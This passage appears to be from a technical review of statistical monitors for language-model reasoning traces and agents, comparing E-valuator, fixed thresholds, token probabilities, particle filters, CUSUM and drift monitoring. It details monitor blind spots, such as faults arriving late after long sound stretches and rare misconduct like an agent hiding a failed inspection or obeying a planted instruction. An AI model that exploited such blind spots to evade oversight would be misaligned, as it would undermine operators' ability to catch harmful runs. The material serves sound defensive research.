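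Recalibrating the verifier's probabilities also failed to control the false alarm rate, and an example in the paper shows why. Suppose a verifier gives 99,000 traces a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 traces a 50% chance, and both figures are right. The first group contains 495 successful traces and the second contains 500. A monitor that flags every trace with a chance of success below 1% flags 495 of the 995 successful traces, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

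E-valuator also stopped faulty traces earlier. On MATH, with a target of 30%, they ran for an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods. Many of the MATH alarms came right after the first step. As with other early signals, such an alarm may mean only that the question looks hard.

On MATH, stopping every flagged trace did only slightly better than skipping questions at random. It used 84% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the questions at random would have saved as many tokens and left an accuracy of about 48%. The best result in the paper, 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens, is a clearer improvement over random skipping. The methods based on the verifier's score alone did worse than random skipping on MATH, where they needed more than 98% of the tokens to match E-valuator's accuracy.

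A few hundred labelled traces were enough for good results. With only 100, the estimated ratios became noisier, and a strict target could prevent any alarm from being raised. Half of the 100 traces are used to set the threshold, and about 28 of those would be sound at Sonnet's accuracy on MATH, but Sadhuka and colleagues' division of $\alpha$ and $\delta$ requires 49 sound traces for a 10% target.

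### One fixed threshold against E-valuator

In July 2026, Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a step's score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the fixed threshold once with ordinary conformal risk control and once with the stricter guarantee, and they ran E-valuator once with Ville's threshold and once with a worst-score threshold. All four monitors used the same scores and calibration data, with target false alarm rates from 5% to 50%.

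The maths test used the Mistral solutions described earlier and others from Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku solved 90% of the MATH problems, while Mistral solved 26%. A process reward model scored each step. Two other tests covered harmful output. One used single responses from FineHarm, which a small model trained for this purpose scored token by token. The other used Anthropic's red-teaming data, which contains conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored these conversations after every turn.

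| Data | False alarms | Detection rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Within the target, except for E-valuator with Ville's threshold at 5% and 10% on Mistral | Similar for E-valuator with a worst-score threshold and the stricter fixed threshold | Fixed thresholds earlier, after about half the trace |
| FineHarm | Within the target | Fixed thresholds highest, close to 100% | Fixed thresholds earlier |
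| Red-teaming | Within the target | E-valuator with a worst-score threshold highest, but below 80% | Fixed thresholds earlier |

E-valuator with Ville's threshold had the highest detection rate on MATH at strict false-alarm targets, but on Mistral it achieved this by raising more false alarms than the target allowed. Sadhuka and colleagues found the same weakness.

The two papers' results for the fixed threshold seem to conflict. It had a much lower detection rate than E-valuator on HotpotQA, but did about as well on MATH in the later comparison. The quality of the scores may explain this. Combining scores adds little when a single bad score is nearly conclusive, but is necessary when each score is only weak evidence. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the fixed thresholds did best on FineHarm, where the verifier was trained for the task, and E-valuator did best on the red-teaming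 data, where the verifier was not.

They also disagree about which method is faster, partly because they measure speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues define detection delay as the share of a trace's steps written when the alarm comes, averaged over the faulty traces the monitor catches. This can penalise a monitor for catching more. Suppose one monitor catches 50 faulty traces, each at the halfway point. A second catches the same 50 at the same point, plus 20 more at 90%. The second monitor's average delay is 61%, compared with 50% for the first, although it is never slower on any trace. The E-valuator paper's average run length has the opposite bias if it counts undetected traces at their full length, as the term usually implies, because a monitor can then lower its average just by catching more traces.

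For an agent that can do serious damage, neither average is enough. The operator also needs to know how many faulty runs the monitor stops before the harmful action. Stopping a maths solution halfway saves half the tokens, but an alarm halfway through an agent's run is too late to prevent a payment the agent made in the second step.

### Token probabilities against a process reward model

The lowest log-probability in each step detected about half of Mistral's faulty traces at a false alarm target near 30%, while the process reward model detected over 90%. Schirmer and colleagues found a large gap between the two signals with all four monitors, so a better statistical method did not make up for the weaker signal. Measures that use the full next-token distribution did about as well as the simple log-probability.

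Detecting half of the faults at a 30% false alarm rate is not far from chance, since random alarms at that rate would detect 30%. If both scores had normal distributions with equal spread, these figures would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 for the log-probabilities and 0.90 for the process reward model. At a 5% false alarm rate, the log-probabilities would then detect about 13% of the faults and the process reward model about 56%. These extrapolations suggest that the difference between the two methods matters even more at false alarm rates an operator would accept.

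The comparison comes from one small model on one maths dataset, and a larger model's probabilities may be more informative. The process reward model also had the advantage of being trained on maths solutions. There may be no verifier of similar quality for misconduct, and the harmful-output tests don't show how well token probabilities would detect it, because they used only safety classifiers.

Schirmer and colleagues set the fixed threshold to limit missed faults on MATH. This kept missed faults at the chosen rate, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5. They say that E-valuator offers no way to limit missed faults, while Sadhuka and colleagues say that a user could swap the roles of sound and faulty traces. The swapped test would clear a trace once the evidence that it was sound became strong enough, and it would clear few faulty traces. But the monitor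 could flag the remaining traces only at the end, so it could not raise an alarm early.

### Tracking hidden modes

A low score from a process reward model can mean that the language model has made a mistake or is going back to fix one. In *Reasoning as a Dynamical System*, Abbas tries to tell these cases apart by assuming that the language model is always in one of three hidden modes, called Normal, Insight and Backtrack. The paper treats the scores as noisy observations of a hidden state that changes differently in each mode.

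A particle filter estimates the current mode by keeping many guesses, called particles, about the sequence of modes so far. When a new score arrives, the filter gives more weight to the particles that predicted it well, then copies those with high weight and drops those with low weight. Suppose 300 of 1,000 equally weighted particles are in Backtrack, and the score falls sharply, which is four times as likely in Backtrack as in the other modes. Backtrack's share of the weight rises from 30% to 1,200/1,900, or about 63%. In Abbas's version, the particles represent only the modes, and the filter computes the rest of the hidden state exactly, which reduces the random error.

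On GSM8K the filter reached an AUROC of 0.850, about the same as strong simpler methods. Its main advantage was calibration, with an average gap of 0.111 between its confidence and actual accuracy, compared with 0.305 for the plain mean of the process reward model's scores. It could also predict whether an answer would be right with, on average, 12% of the steps still to come, without becoming less accurate.

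Better calibration doesn't help an alarm catch more faults. An operator could also recalibrate the plain mean on labelled traces, which might remove much of the difference in calibration. The names of the modes are interpretations, and a model in the Backtrack mode may be doing what it should.

### Change-point detection

Change-point detectors look for the moment when a series of scores starts to behave differently. The best-known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. With $\mu$ as the normal mean of the score $s_t$ and $k$ as a small allowance for noise, it computes

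$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + s_t - \mu - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $G_t$ passes a threshold. Suppose the normal mean entropy is 0.8 nats, the allowance is 0.1 and the threshold is 1. If the entropy rises to 1.2 and stays there, each step adds 0.3, and the alarm comes at the fourth step. A single spike to 1.6 adds only 0.7 and then fades.

Chen and colleagues tried CUSUM and a rate-of-change detector on their instability signal. CUSUM rarely raised an alarm, while the rate-of-change detector often did. The signal's peak height predicted wrong answers better than the detectors' yes-or-no alarms did, so they kept peak height as their main score.

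This is weak evidence against change-point detection in general. This kind of comparison puts yes-or-no labels at a disadvantage, as with Cochran's no-rise rule. The results also depended heavily on the thresholds, which Chen and colleagues did not match to a common false alarm rate, and their traces stopped at 128 tokens, which leaves CUSUM little time to accumulate evidence. A more basic problem with change-point detection is that sound reasoning also changes abruptly, for example when a model drops one approach and starts another.

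In CUSUM, a long sound beginning doesn't count in the trace's favour, because $G_t$ never falls below zero. A sound beginning lowers a likelihood ratio, so a later fault takes longer to detect, which could matter for agents. With the verifier that gives low scores to 30% of sound steps, 20 sound steps would typically reduce the ratio to about 0.025. If an agent then obeyed a planted instruction and every later score were low, the ratio would take ten steps to reach 20, compared with five from a fresh start. E-valuator could learn to give recent scores more weight, but only if its calibration set includes traces that go wrong late. Resetting the ratio to 1 whenever it fell below 1 would also solve the problem, but the guarantee from Ville's inequality would no longer hold, and false alarms would again accumulate with trace length.

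### Watching for drift across many traces

An operator also needs to know whether the system as a whole is getting worse. The inputs to a deployed model change constantly, and most changes do no harm. If more users start writing in Portuguese and the model answers them just as well, an alarm would only be a nuisance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore tests whether the error rate has risen. Operators can run the test continuously without increasing the false alarm rate.

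The method requires true labels for some of the model's answers. It computes a lower confidence bound for the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound for the original error rate plus a tolerance. The lower bound holds simultaneously at all times, so the operator can check it after every batch.

Labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels from another model and use a few true labels to correct their bias. The estimated error rate is

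$$\hat R = \eta\,\tilde r_U + (r_L - \eta\,\tilde r_L)$$

Here $\tilde r_U$ is the error rate on answers without true labels according to the other model, $r_L$ is the true error rate on the labelled answers, and $\tilde r_L$ is the error rate on those same labelled answers according to the other model. The weight $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the other model.

Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the other model judges 12% of 1,500 answers to be wrong. On 100 answers that people have checked, it judges 13% to be wrong, but 18% actually are. It underestimates the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. The correction removes the bias on average, however inaccurate the other model is. An accurate model also makes the estimate less noisy, so the confidence bound is tighter and the alarm comes sooner.

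Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answering questions from several exam and common-sense datasets. At each time step, the monitor received one answer with a true label and 15 answers without one. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the method that uses only true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. In simulations without a harmful shift, false alarms stayed below the target.

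Even the fastest of these alarms came 170 steps after the limit was passed, and the model gave about 2,700 answers in between. Averaging adds to the delay because the good early period keeps the average down. Suppose the error rate is 20% for 200 steps and then jumps to 40%. The average passes 25% after another 67 steps. If the good period had lasted 2,000 steps, the average would have taken 667 steps to pass 25%.

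Drift monitoring can show an operator that conditions have changed enough to harm performance and that the thresholds for single traces may need recalibration, but it can't identify the faulty traces. It would be much less useful for detecting rare misconduct. If the share of traces in which an agent hides a failed inspection rose from 0.1% to 1%, the increase would be too small to justify an alarm from a monitor with a tolerance of one percentage point, even with perfect labels.
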